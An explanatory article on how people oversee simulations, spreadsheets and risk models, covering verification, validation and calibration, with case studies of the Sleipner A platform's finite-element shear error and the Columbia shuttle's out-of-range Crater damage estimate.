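# Human oversight of model-based decision tools: simulations, spreadsheets and risk models

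## Models, simulations and spreadsheets as decision tools, and where people can check them

A model-based decision tool is a calculation that people use to estimate something they cannot observe, or cannot observe yet, before they make a choice. It is built around a model, which is a simplified, computable description of part of the world that turns inputs into estimates. The model may be a million lines of engineering code or one sheet of a workbook. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British civil service's guide to checking analysis, sorts models into descriptive (what is?), predictive (what might be?) and prescriptive (what should be done if?). Bank supervisors and legislators sometimes define "model" more narrowly, and a tool outside their definition can go without the checks they require for models.

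An engineer designing a bridge divides the drawing into thousands of small blocks, gives each block a stiffness and a weight, and has a computer calculate how force passes from block to block when loaded trucks stand on the deck. Running a model to see how a system would behave under given conditions is called simulation, and the engineer uses the resulting stresses to decide how much steel to order. A bank with 1,000 loans of $100,000 each assumes that 2% of borrowers will default in a year and that it will lose 40% of each defaulted loan. From these figures it calculates an expected loss of $800,000, which it uses in deciding how much capital to hold. A town's finance officer multiplies the number of people in care by the cost per person, adds 3% for inflation, and sets a tax rate from the total. The finance officer's calculation has assumptions, equations and inputs like the other two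 and can fail in the same places, though few people would call it a model.

### From the world to the decision

A decision based on a model depends on the model's assumptions, equations, code, inputs and output. Any of these can be wrong, and people can check each one, though one person can seldom check them all.

Modelling starts with assumptions because somebody has to decide what to leave out. The bridge model may ignore wind. The bank may suppose that one borrower's default has nothing to do with another's. Every later step depends on these choices, yet they tend to get the least scrutiny. The US National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) observed that review panels often begin by accepting a model's key assumptions and spend their effort on how the modellers built and applied it. It also cited limited evidence from groundwater work that new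 data overturn the underlying picture of the site in 20 to 30% of analyses. One remedy, recommended by the Government Analysis Function, is a log that records each assumption, its likely effect, how reliable it is, who made it and who signed it off. It helps to show the log to someone from outside the team because equally qualified experts often disagree about the right assumptions, as Erica Thompson points out in writing about her book *Escape From Model Land*.

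Solving the equations adds further approximations. Computers solve most continuous equations by dividing them into steps, and steps that are too coarse can flatten a sharp peak. The error may also differ between results from the same model. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) gives the example of a structural part whose maximum stress is much less certain than its average stress. An engineer who cares about the maximum can rerun the model with smaller steps and see whether it changes.

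People can also check the code, where a formula may have the wrong sign or a spreadsheet total may miss the bottom row. They can run it on a problem whose answer they already know, repeat part of the work by hand, have an independent person read it, and rerun all the old tests after every change. These checks catch gross faults but cannot show that none remain. The National Research Council quoted a US Environmental Protection Agency finding that even codes in wide use for more than a decade had encountered conditions that made their solutions unstable.

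Correct code will process bad inputs without raising an error. An input may be out of date, in the wrong unit, or a stand-in for something nobody measured. People can check an input by tracing it back to its source, and the Government Analysis Function suggests giving data a "sunset date" after which somebody must refresh or review them.

Outputs mislead most easily when they are given as a single number. The National Research Council describes a hypothetical stockpile in which each weapon has a 10% chance of failing. If the cause is random manufacturing faults, about one weapon in ten is a dud. If the cause is a 10% chance that the science behind the design is wrong, either all the weapons work or none do. Similarly, the bank's expected loss is $800,000 whether its borrowers default independently or all depend on one employer with a 2% chance of closing. In the first case, the bank loses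 about $800,000 in most years. In the second, it loses nothing in most years and $40 million in the year the employer closes. A person who asks for the spread of outcomes, and what drives it, will see the difference.

The last point to check is the decision itself. Svetlova and Dirksen (2014), in *Models at Work*, argue that people who use models to make decisions face three pressures that scientists seldom face to the same degree: they are short of time, they have to act on incomplete knowledge, and they must justify what they did to a wide audience. A number can appeal to them simply because it helps with that justification. Svetlova and Dirksen also place the start of the decision much earlier than most people would, at the moment when someone commissions the model, because the commission largely settles which questions the model can answer. A good simulation of parked trucks doesn't help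 an official who needs to know about earthquakes. At this stage, people can check whether the model answers the question that the decision raises.

### A correct calculation from a wrong model

Most checking of these tools is either verification or validation. Verification means checking that the calculation does what its designers intended. Validation means checking that the model matches the real world well enough for a stated use.

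If gravity is the only force at work, a ball dropped from a height of *h* metres reaches the ground after

*t* = √(2*h*/*g*) seconds,

where *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.81 metres per second squared. The National Research Council uses this model for a bowling ball. Its imaginary experimenters have a tower 60 metres high and want to predict a fall from 100 metres, which they have no means of testing. The formula gives 4.5 seconds. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the figure, and that is verification. For a bowling ball it is also close to the truth, because air hardly slows something so heavy.

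Suppose the ball is a basketball. The formula still gives 4.5 seconds, and the arithmetic is still right, but a basketball with a mass of 0.62 kilograms, a radius of 12 centimetres and a typical drag coefficient of 0.5 would take about 6.2 seconds. The designers left out air resistance, so somebody has to drop a basketball and time it to find the 1.7-second error, which rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal.

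| Height of drop | Gravity-only model | Fall with air resistance | Gravity-only model, with *g* tuned to 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.43 s | 1.48 s | 1.75 s |
| 60 m | 3.50 s | 4.29 s | 4.29 s |
| 100 m | 4.52 s | 6.21 s | 5.54 s |

The height they drop it from matters. At 10 metres the model is out by a twentieth of a second, less than the tenth of a second the council allows for timing error, so a team that tested only from that height would find nothing wrong.

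The right-hand column shows calibration, which means tuning a model's adjustable numbers until its results fit observed data. Suppose the team measures 4.29 seconds from the top of the tower and lowers *g* to 6.5 to close the gap. The model now fits perfectly at 60 metres, but it is less accurate than before at 10 metres, and its predicted time at 100 metres is still two-thirds of a second too short. A physicist would object because gravity on Earth is nowhere near 6.5, and the National Research Council accordingly limits calibration to values within a "physically defensible range". With a groundwater model or a loan model, people may have no independent way to know the right value, so the tuned number can make up for whatever the designers forgot without anyone noticing.

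The heights and balls that the team has tested make up the model's validated range, which is the set of conditions under which people have compared it with real data. NASA's (2026) handbook for models and simulations adds that the comparison must have been favourable, and it uses "limits of operation" for the boundary beyond which the accuracy of the results is indeterminate. The program returns a number on either side of that boundary and may give no sign that the boundary has been crossed.

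It can also be hard to say which new cases a model's tests cover. The National Research Council gives the example of a model tested on a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball, then applied to a softball. The softball is within their range of size and density but has a different surface, and the council says that how to allow for such differences is an open research question. The problem is worse for models with dozens of inputs, since nearly every new case differs from all the tested ones in some combination of respects. The council therefore concluded that simply declaring a model "validated" cannot be justified. A proper statement gives the quantity estimated, the accuracy of the estimate, and the conditions under which that accuracy holds.

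Verification is easier than validation. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, thought that people could verify models with a high degree of confidence, and identified validation as the major bottleneck. However, people use both terms in different ways. Some hydrologists have used "verification" for a comparison with data held back from calibration, which is closer to validation in the sense used here. The British guidance defines validation by whether the analysis meets its users' needs. When a cover sheet describes a model as verified, it is worth asking what the checkers compared.

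### Whether anyone can prove a model right

Rykiel (1996) noted that some ecologists treated validation as essential while other writers considered it impossible. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made the best-known case for impossibility in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They had in mind models such as those of the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where officials wanted assurance about the distant future. They used "verify" to mean "show to be true", which is stronger than checking a calculation.

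The argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. A proof is closed because its author defines what the symbols mean and nothing outside it can affect the result. A natural system is open because modellers know its properties only from scattered samples, they measure on a smaller scale than the model's blocks, and their data already contain assumptions. So when a prediction fails, they often cannot tell whether the main idea or a supporting assumption is wrong.

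A successful prediction is no easier to interpret than a failed one. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors can cancel, so that a faulty model looks correct. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Suppose someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home." You find them at home the next day and conclude that it is raining, but they may have stayed in for some other reason. Matching observations do make a model more probable. Oreskes and colleagues call this confirmation, which is always a matter of degree.

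They especially criticized calibration. Modellers would tune a model to half of the data, test it on the other half, find a poor match, and tune it again. They called a fit achieved only through repeated adjustment "forced empirical adequacy", and argued that such a model's predictions deserve less trust than the word "verified" suggests. Some evidence for this came from a review of five studies that compared groundwater predictions with what later happened, in which none of the models had predicted accurately.

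People who respond to this argument usually accept most of it, but ask instead whether a model suits its purpose. The National Research Council described a model in 2007 as a "tool" built for a task, not a "truth-generating machine". It preferred the word "evaluation", which does not presume a favourable result, and wanted evaluation to continue throughout a model's life. Evaluators would check whether the model rests on accepted science and methods, does its designated job, and behaves roughly like the system it represents. By this standard, the basketball calculation's error of 1.7 seconds is acceptable if the user needs the answer to within two seconds, but not if half a second matters.

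Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated this reply. Engineers at Yucca Mountain had already proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, namely compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues answered that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. They also asked who decides what is acceptable when somebody relaxes a target that no model can meet.

The reply seems right as a guide to practice, since people must decide with some model, even if it is only in their heads. But it does not fully answer the objection, because a model can be called adequate only once a person has named its purpose and the tolerable error. Those are judgements about consequences, and testing the model cannot settle them.

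How much the logical worry matters also depends on how often people can check a model's predictions against what happened. Weather forecasters can do so every day. In records from Norman, Oklahoma, that the National Research Council reproduces, 90% of daily high temperatures fell within 6°F of the official forecast. For the simple rule that tomorrow will be like today, the range was 14°F. This comparison shows that the atmospheric model is useful, even without proof that the model is correct. The finance officer learns the true cost of care within a year. The bank may wait decades for a very bad year, and the keepers of a waste repository will never see most of the period their model covers. The longer the wait, the more oversight depends on people scrutinizing the assumptions.

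### Three human roles

"Oversight" covers at least three jobs: reviewing a model before use, judging each output as it appears, and taking responsibility for the decision.

The reviewer checks assumptions, equations, code and test results, usually with some time to spare. Under the British guidance, the person who formally checks an analysis must be independent of whoever produced it, and more effort should go into checking work that is more complex or where an error could do more harm. Independence is not enough if the modellers can ignore the reviewer. American bank supervisors ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Approval for one purpose does not cover every other purpose, and NASA has a separate step, the use assessment, to determine whether a model is acceptable for a newly proposed use.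 A reviewer cannot inspect inputs that do not exist yet.

Checking an individual result falls to the person who sees it, such as an engineer reading a stress plot or a loan officer assessing an applicant. This person may override the tool by departing from its recommendation. To do so sensibly, they need something to compare with the output, such as a fact about the case that the model lacks or a rough estimate of their own. A loan officer may know that the applicant's employer is about to close, but has probably never seen the code and could not say which conditions the developers tested. Automation bias can also affect their judgment. This is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to stop looking for problems when it gives no warning, even when other information shows that it is wrong.

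Taking responsibility for the decision requires less technical skill and more authority. Thompson describes a decision-maker, probably not an expert, who must choose between models from experts who disagree. Someone in that position may be tempted to attribute the decision to the model. She argues that when infrastructure or product safety is at stake, there is a legal and ethical duty to get out of "model land" and find out how the results apply to the real world.

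An organisation can make that duty harder to avoid by naming an accountable owner, a person who must answer for a model and its use. The Government Analysis Function partly does this. It allows a committee to commission, carry out, check or approve an analysis, but says one person should be accountable for each of those tasks. A department that buys in modelling remains accountable for meeting the standard. If time runs out before the checks are complete, the analysts should say so in writing and state the known limitations, so that anyone relying on the result knows what nobody has checked.

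## The Sleipner A platform, 1991: an error inside a structural simulation

The equations for the force that the designers of the Sleipner A gas platform most needed to know were simple and well understood, but their computer solution was about half the true value. This is nearly the reverse of the problem with the gravity-only formula for a falling basketball, where the arithmetic is correct but the physics is incomplete.

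Statoil, Norway's state oil company, planned to stand the platform in the North Sea on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. Engineers call this a gravity base structure (GBS) because its own weight holds it on the seabed. Norwegian Contractors built it in a fjord near Stavanger as a cluster of 24 cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular gaps known as tricells. The tricells were open at the top, so as the base went down, seawater filled them and pushed hard against their walls.

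To fit the deck, the builders had to flood the base with ballast water until it floated about 20 metres deeper than it would stand in service. They were testing this operation on 23 August 1991 when, at 05:49, people on board heard a loud bang and then two smaller ones. Water poured into a drilling shaft at almost 1,000 tonnes a minute, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. The pumps could not keep up. All 22 people escaped. The base went under about 18 minutes after the first bang and imploded on its way to the bottom.

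Published figures for the loss range from $180 million to $700 million because they cover different losses. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) gives $180 million for the concrete structure and about $700 million for the total loss. An early news report, Oil & Gas Journal's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas*, valued the structure at 1.3 billion kroner, or $194 million. Lindberg puts the cost of the wreck at about 1.8 billion kroner and insurance payments to the field's owners at 2.3 billion, roughly $340 million at the news report's exchange rate.

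### How the simulation lost half the force

Nobody can solve the stress equations exactly for a shape as complicated as Sleipner's. Finite-element analysis, the block-by-block method of the bridge example, gives an approximate solution. Engineers call the blocks elements. The program treats each element as deforming in a simple way, calculates the force needed to deform it, and makes neighbouring elements move together where they touch. This produces a very large set of simultaneous equations, which the computer solves to find how far the corners of each element move. It then calculates the stresses inside the elements from those movements. Norwegian Contractors used a program called NASTRAN and about 23,000 elements for the "global analysis", the calculation of forces throughout the base.

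The critical force was shear, which tends to make one part of a wall slide past the part next to it. A tricell wall behaves like an evenly loaded beam held at both ends. The shear is zero in the middle and increases linearly to a maximum at each end, where the wall meets the joint. The program calculated stresses at points inside the elements, so the analysts had to extrapolate from those points to find the shear at the ends.

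The simulation divided each tricell wall into only a few elements. According to Wackers's *Resonating Cultures* (2004), which draws on interviews and company records, the design team found that the walls were too long for their thickness. The team shortened them by filling the sharp corners with concrete, which cut the number of elements in each wall from six to four. Some of these elements were skewed, with corners 13 or 26 degrees away from a right angle.

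The shape of the elements can greatly affect the accuracy of the calculated shear. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, tests a simplified copy of the wall. With rectangular elements, the stress at an element's centre gave the correct average shear at that position. With distorted elements similar to Sleipner's, the shear calculated this way was about 48% wrong at that position, and about 62% wrong if an engineer used it as the value at the end of the wall. The forces at the elements' corners gave the exact shear however coarse the elements were, so the same kind of analysis could still produce a correct figure. *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013), a student paper, says that Sleipner's analysts extended the interior values to the edge along a parabola when they should have used a straight line.

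Statoil's investigators found that the calculated shear forces in the area that failed were only 53% of the correct values, a shortfall of 47%, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). Other accounts put the shortfall at 43% or 45%. Ordinary safety margins do not cover an error of this size. With the safety factor of 1.5 that Collins and colleagues use, a wall built exactly to the calculated shear would still have had only about four-fifths of the strength it needed at the planned depth (1.5 × 0.53 ≈ 0.8).

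### The other errors

Statoil named two further errors. The designers had detailed the reinforcing steel in the corners of the tricells poorly, and it could not handle the forces there. They had also given the joint the same shear reinforcement as the walls next to it instead of designing it separately. Statoil concluded that the design would have been wrong even with correct forces from the global analysis, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

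The amount of missing steel was small. A bar about a metre long, with a plate welded to each end, ran across each joint. Lower down, the walls also contained stirrups, thinner steel ties that strengthen concrete against shear, but these stopped just below where the wall broke. Collins and colleagues calculated that the tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued upwards or the bars had been half a metre longer. With either change, the base would probably have survived the test, though without the full safety margin.

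Those calculations came from a new finite-element analysis that Olav Olsen, the engineering firm responsible for the design, commissioned after the accident. The new analysis was finer than the first and included a realistic model of how reinforced concrete behaves as it fails. It predicted that the wall would break under the pressure of a column of water 62 metres high. The estimated height at the actual failure was 65 metres. The agreement is impressive, although the analysts were working after the event. Norwegian Contractors' tests of eight full-scale sections also confirmed the cause, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

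Collins and colleagues found another fault, outside the simulation. The designers had estimated the wall's strength with formulas from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which greatly overstated how much compression along a wall helps it resist shear. By those formulas, the wall would have held until the water reached 120 metres, nearly twice the real figure. This was a failure of validation, because the formulas did not match real concrete, whereas the simulation's low shear force was a failure of verification, because the program had not accurately solved the intended equations. The base failed within its planned conditions, before the test reached the intended depth of 70 metres.

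### Why the reviewers approved it

Wackers reports that Olav Olsen raised the skewed elements in October 1988, and that Veritec, the outside firm checking the design, was also concerned about irregular elements. Two consultants then went through every case and proposed corrections to some elements in the domes above the cells. The team decided that the ones in the tricells did not matter, because the handbook it used for NASTRAN allowed skew angles of up to 45 degrees and similar elements had passed review on an earlier platform, Gullfaks C.

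Wackers therefore rejects the usual account of a "fundamental error". In his view, the engineers broke no clear rule and made a series of sensible savings in weight and cost. Their work passed every quality check, so the mistakes became visible only once the base had sunk. Statoil's investigators, however, thought internal controls should have revealed the errors, and criticized the project for relying on the global analysis with few independent evaluations of its results.

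Wackers is persuasive about the elements, where the team had to use judgement and did so openly. His argument is weaker for the shear force. The reviewers debated whether the elements were acceptable, but a person can test the resulting force without judging the elements, and NAFEMS concludes that the original engineers apparently never tested it.

The designers' software examined several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of load and picked out the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. It underestimated the shear at the ends of the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, so it left them off the list. Engineers were therefore least likely to check the places where the program was most wrong. An independent check has to include some places that engineers choose from their own understanding of the structure.

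### The check by hand

For an evenly loaded wall held in the same way at both ends, each end carries half the load. The shear at the support is therefore

*V* = *pL*/2,

where *p* is the water pressure and *L* is the span of the wall. Pressure is the density of the water times gravity times depth. Taking seawater at 1,025 kilograms per cubic metre and the failure depth of 65 metres,

*p* = 1,025 × 9.81 × 65 ≈ 654,000 newtons per square metre.

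The simplified wall in the NAFEMS exercise has a span of 5 metres, so

*V* = 654,000 × 5 / 2 ≈ 1,630,000 newtons,

or 1,630 kilonewtons for each metre of the wall's height. That is about the weight of 167 tonnes. If the simulation gave 53% of the correct value, its figure for the same depth would have been about 870 kilonewtons. The span is approximate, but a wall half a metre shorter would lower the hand result by only a tenth. An engineer with a calculator could have seen within minutes that something was badly wrong.

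The check would have missed the fault in the concrete code, because it gives the force on the wall, not the wall's strength. The code's failure depth of 120 metres was greater than the 105 metres required with the safety factor, so an engineer who corrected the shear but trusted the code could still have approved the wall. The check would also not have shown that the steel bars were too short. It works for shear because shear follows directly from the balance of forces, but the bending in the wall and the force along it depend on how stiff the joint is, so a hand calculation can only estimate them. Still, a discrepancy of nearly half would have given the team a strong reason to examine the joint, where it might have found the other faults.

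After the accident, the engineers expected that correcting the software would take a long time, so they designed the replacement with the slide-rule methods of 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results arrived, they had finished the design and built most of the structure. They joined it to the deck in April 1993, and gas production began that August.

On the day of the sinking, Norwegian Contractors told Shell that the same error had occurred in the base it was building for Shell's Draugen platform. Shell stopped work and ordered independent analyses from its own staff and from outside. The analyses took about three months and agreed with the contractor's physical tests, so construction resumed. Shell's manager for the base, Sigbjørn Egeland, told the Norwegian Petroleum Museum that from then on the company had to test every important conclusion with independent experts.

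Engineers drew somewhat different lessons from the accident. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Ivar, 1997), a paper from the research institute SINTEF, called for more teaching of basic structural mechanics and for commercial software that warns users when errors are likely. Collins and colleagues wanted simple hand calculations done every time, noting that expensive and very formal quality assurance had missed the errors. Such checks are easy to leave out. *Report 886* from CROSS, a scheme that collects safety reports about structures, describes a faulty computer model of a concrete slab supporting a masonry wall. Apparently nobody took the quick look at the stresses in the wall that would have exposed the mistake.

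### The engineer in responsible charge

Police found no evidence of criminal negligence at Sleipner. Norwegian Contractors and its owner, Aker, paid 340 million kroner to settle a claim by the insurers and self-insured owners, and Aker paid another 45 million for delays. Neither company admitted liability, and the settlements did not establish who should have caught the wrong shear force.

Licensing rules in the United States try to settle that question before anything is built. They require a professional engineer to be in "responsible charge" of the work, which the model law for state licensing defines as "direct control and personal supervision". In its position statement *responsible charge*, the National Society of Professional Engineers expects this engineer to be actively engaged from conception to completion, and to make the engineering decisions or direct the people who do. Someone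 who first sees the drawings when they are finished does not meet that standard. The engineer is responsible for the calculations as part of the work, whether they were done with a slide rule or with NASTRAN. The role resembles that of an accountable owner in government, except that the engineer's professional licence is at stake.

Engineering bodies have applied the same principle to AI. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, holds engineers completely responsible "regardless of the degree of AI assistance". Engineers must know and control all aspects of the work, including the data they put into an AI model, and be able to answer questions about the decisions made. They must also keep calculations, drawings, inputs and outputs as evidence that they were in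 charge. In Canada, the Newfoundland and Labrador regulator, PEGNL, assumes in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) that its members already use AI tools. The guideline supports "responsible, transparent, and confident use" and gives examples of appropriate and inappropriate uses. The ethics board of NSPE, a professional society, has also issued a case on AI in engineering practice (*PE Matters*, 2025).

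These rules make it hard for an engineer to blame the software, but a calculation can be well documented and signed by a responsible engineer and still be wrong. Sleipner's designers had documented procedures, outside reviewers and long experience, yet they accepted a shear force that was about half what it should have been. An engineer who signs an AI-produced calculation for a similar wall needs to do the simple check they left out, which is to calculate the shear force from the depth of the water and the span of the wall. This check works even if nobody can explain how the AI reached its answer.

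## The space shuttle Columbia, 2003: a model used outside its tested range

The engineers who assessed the damage to the space shuttle Columbia went wrong by using a formula far outside its tested range, not by miscalculating. The formula gave cautious answers for small pieces of ice and foam, but they applied it to a piece of foam about 400 times larger than any in its tests. Sleipner's designers, by contrast, got a wrong answer to a problem that was routine for their program.

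About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 530 miles per hour. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam broke open a panel on the wing's leading edge. These panels were made of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a brittle composite that withstands extreme heat. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air flowed through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure from the inside. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts on board.

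Analysts had noticed the strike on film the day after launch, while Columbia still had two weeks in orbit. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so engineers had to estimate the damage.

### The Crater equation

Most of the shuttle's underside was covered in fragile insulating tiles. To estimate how far debris would penetrate them, Boeing's analysts used a tool called Crater. Engineers had developed its equation in 1966, during the Apollo programme, for impacts by tiny meteoroids, and others adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. It gives the depth of the hole as

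*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × *ρ*^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) ÷ (*S*^(1/4) × *T*^(1/6)),

where *L*, *d* and *ρ* are the length, diameter and density of the debris. *V* is the part of its speed at right angles to the tile, and *V*₀ is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. *S* and *T* are the tile's strength and density. The exponents determine how much each variable matters. Doubling the density of the debris makes the hole about 21% deeper, for example, while doubling its speed above the threshold makes the hole 59% deeper. The number 0.0195 comes from calibration against tests.

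Those tests covered a narrow range. Experimenters dropped ice on tiles in 1978 and fired foam at them in 1979 and 1999, but no piece was larger than 3 cubic inches (about 50 cubic centimetres), and each hit a single tile rather than a group of tiles arranged as on the shuttle. The experimenters didn't test larger pieces because nobody believed such debris could hit the shuttle. Within this range Crater usually predicted more damage than the debris caused, so engineers called it "conservative". They normally used it on launch day to decide whether ice on the fuel tank was dangerous. Columbia was the first shuttle they assessed with it during a flight.

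The board compared the test conditions and the equation's stated limits with the figures for Columbia:

| Quantity | Tests or stated limit | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of debris (tests) | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Cylinder (tests) | Up to 3 in long, 0.375 in across | 20 in long, 6 in across |
| Block (tests) | Up to 3 × 1 × 1 in | 20 × 10 × 6 in |
| Diameter, *d* (limit) | 0.4 to 2 in | 6 in |
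| Length ÷ diameter (limit) | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (limit) | 1 to 3 lb per cubic foot | 2.4 lb per cubic foot |
| Speed (limit) | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

Someone who checked only the equation's stated limits would have found one problem, a diameter three times too large. The gap in volume between the tests and the flight was much bigger, but it was easier to miss because volume does not appear in the equation. During the mission the team thought this gap was even bigger, because one of its estimates put the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the largest test piece.

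The effect of size on the answer is easy to calculate. Depth is proportional to (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d*, if everything else stays the same. For the largest test cylinder this is

(3/0.375)^0.45 × 0.375 ≈ 0.96,

and for the cylinder that stood in for Columbia's foam it is

(20/6)^0.45 × 6 ≈ 10.3.

The predicted hole is therefore about 11 times deeper, so a quarter-inch dent becomes a 2.7-inch hole, about the thickness of the thicker tiles in the analysis. The multiplication is correct, but the prediction depends on an exponent fitted to small debris also holding for a block the size of a suitcase. A large block may behave differently, for example because it can hit several tiles at once. The equation also has no term for the block's width. The cylinder used to represent the block, 20 inches long and 6 inches across, has a volume of about 565 cubic inches, less than half the block's volume.

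### A prediction deeper than the tile

Over the first weekend, a Boeing engineer in Houston entered two estimates of the foam's size, along with its speed and angle, into Crater. He was formally trained and certified to use Crater, but he had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. He did not consult Boeing's more experienced analysts in Huntington Beach, California, who had performed or overseen all such work until then. In an October 2002 assessment, the shuttle programme had predicted that moving Boeing's work to Houston would increase the risk to flights through 2003, because few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate.

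In slides dated 23 January, Boeing (2003) listed the results of nine calculations for different impact points and types of tile. In six, the predicted hole was deeper than the tile. The worst predicted hole was 4.7 inches deep, in a tile no more than 2.8 inches thick. Taken literally, these predictions meant that the foam had exposed the aluminium skin, which could burn through during re-entry.

The engineers discounted the prediction because Crater had overestimated the damage in its calibration tests and because it treated each tile as uniform, although the bottom layer was denser and much stronger than the rest. They concluded that the foam might have stripped several tiles down to this layer but had gone no further.

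The first reason was weaker than the second. Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but this did not show that it would also overestimate the damage from a piece with 400 times the volume. The second reason was about the tile itself, so it would have some merit whatever the size of the debris. However, the board found that the team had no theoretical or experimental support for assuming that the foam would stop at the dense layer.

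Boeing's figures suggest one source of the overestimate. A slide that the board reprinted gives about 200 feet per second as the speed, at right angles to the tile, at which a 3-cubic-inch piece breaks the coating. Columbia's foam was moving almost parallel to the wing, so little of its speed counted. In the worst case, the angle was 13 degrees and the speed 720 feet per second, which gives

*V* = 720 × sin 13° ≈ 162 feet per second.

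In the other cases *V* was between 73 and 118. All of these speeds are below 200, so with that threshold the equation would have predicted no damage. But in the four calculations that used the lightest tile and the same hole width, the predicted depth is almost exactly proportional to *V*^(2/3), which is what the equation gives when *V*₀ is close to zero. If the analysts did set *V*₀ that low, the choice was cautious, because the slide also noted that the threshold depended on the size of the debris, and the tests had not included anything large. It would also explain why, in Boeing's words, Crater "reports damage for test conditions that show no damage".

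### The estimate for the leading edge

The team had less evidence for the RCC panels. It used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated in 1984 by firing cylinders of ice at RCC. The cylinders were 3.75 inches long and less than an inch across. Engineers had used ice because they considered it the only realistic threat to the panels. The formula was meant to help designers choose how thick to make the RCC, not to assess damage during a flight.

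According to this formula, debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. A separate analysis of the foam's path produced 15 possible strike regions. Twelve were on tiles and only one was on the RCC leading edge. The foam would strike there at 21 degrees, so the formula predicted a hole.

The engineers reasoned that foam would do less harm than ice because it is less dense. They concluded that foam would not penetrate at angles of up to 21 degrees, the same angle as in the one scenario that worried them. The direction of the adjustment was reasonable, but they had no test or calculation to show how large it should be, and some of them were uncomfortable with it. They did no other analysis of the RCC and concentrated on the tiles.

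### What reached the managers

The engineers knew their inputs were poor. In slides dated 21 January, Boeing (2003) noted that the foam's path was too uncertain for a good prediction of where it had hit. The team therefore wanted military telescopes or satellites to photograph the wing. Rodney Rocha, its co-chair from NASA, warned in an email that without better images the answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible".

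People asked for pictures three times, through different channels. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, stopped the military's preparations on 22 January after several managers told her they had no "requirement" for images. She never asked the engineers analysing the strike whether they needed any. They heard they would have to show a "mandatory need", which they could hardly do without the pictures. The board pointed out that the engineers had to prove the flight was unsafe, a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that a flight is safe.

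On 24 January the team spent 40 minutes briefing Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the mission. They told him that the foam was far larger than anything in Crater's database. An hour later, McCormack gave the Mission Management Team a summary of about three minutes, without the slides. He called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and reported possible damage to the tiles, but no burn-through. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle, but did not say that the team had used Crater outside its tested range.

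This omission mattered more than the uncertainties he did report. If only the inputs are uncertain, an analyst can run the model with several debris sizes and angles, and the true answer will probably lie among the results. The engineers had presented five such scenarios, but if the model is untested for debris of that size, all five may be wrong in the same way. A manager who heard only about the uncertain inputs could reasonably have thought that the scenarios covered the danger.

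The engineers put the warning at the bottom of their own slide, which was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information who studied the slide for the board, suggested that a better title would have ended with "Irrelevance of Two Models".

The managers were not looking for signs of serious damage either. Foam had hit shuttles for more than 20 years, and they had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. They too were reasoning from smaller strikes to a larger one. They asked no technical questions at the meeting, and Ham confirmed with McCormack that the only consequence would be repairs after landing. The official minutes do not mention the foam.

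### Did the engineers ignore a correct warning?

After the accident, investigators fired large pieces of foam at tiles on a landing-gear door and saw insignificant damage at angles below 20 degrees. If the foam had hit Columbia's own door, it would have arrived at about 5 degrees. The tests therefore do not support the popular account that a computer predicted disaster and the engineers explained the prediction away.

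An independent model based on the physics of the materials gave the same result. For the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), Southwest Research Institute crushed samples of foam and tile to measure their strength, then simulated impacts at different speeds and angles. The tile stays intact if the pressure on its surface remains below about 50 pounds per square inch, and that pressure depends on the foam's speed at right angles to the tile. In the simulations, a 1-inch cube moving at 700 feet per second did no damage at 15 degrees but left a crater at 23 degrees. Its speed at right angles to the tile was about 181 feet per second in the first case and 274 in the second, on either side of the 200 on Boeing's slide. The model also matched the tests of large foam on the landing-gear door. The holes of several inches that Crater predicted were therefore almost certainly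 a false alarm.

The foam had hit the leading edge. Investigators used a gas gun to fire a 1.67-pound block of foam at RCC panels from other shuttles. The impact on panel 6 left a 5.5-inch crack, which probably would not have let in enough hot air to cause serious damage. On panel 8, the most likely point of impact on Columbia, a block travelling at 777 feet per second made a hole about 16 by 17 inches.

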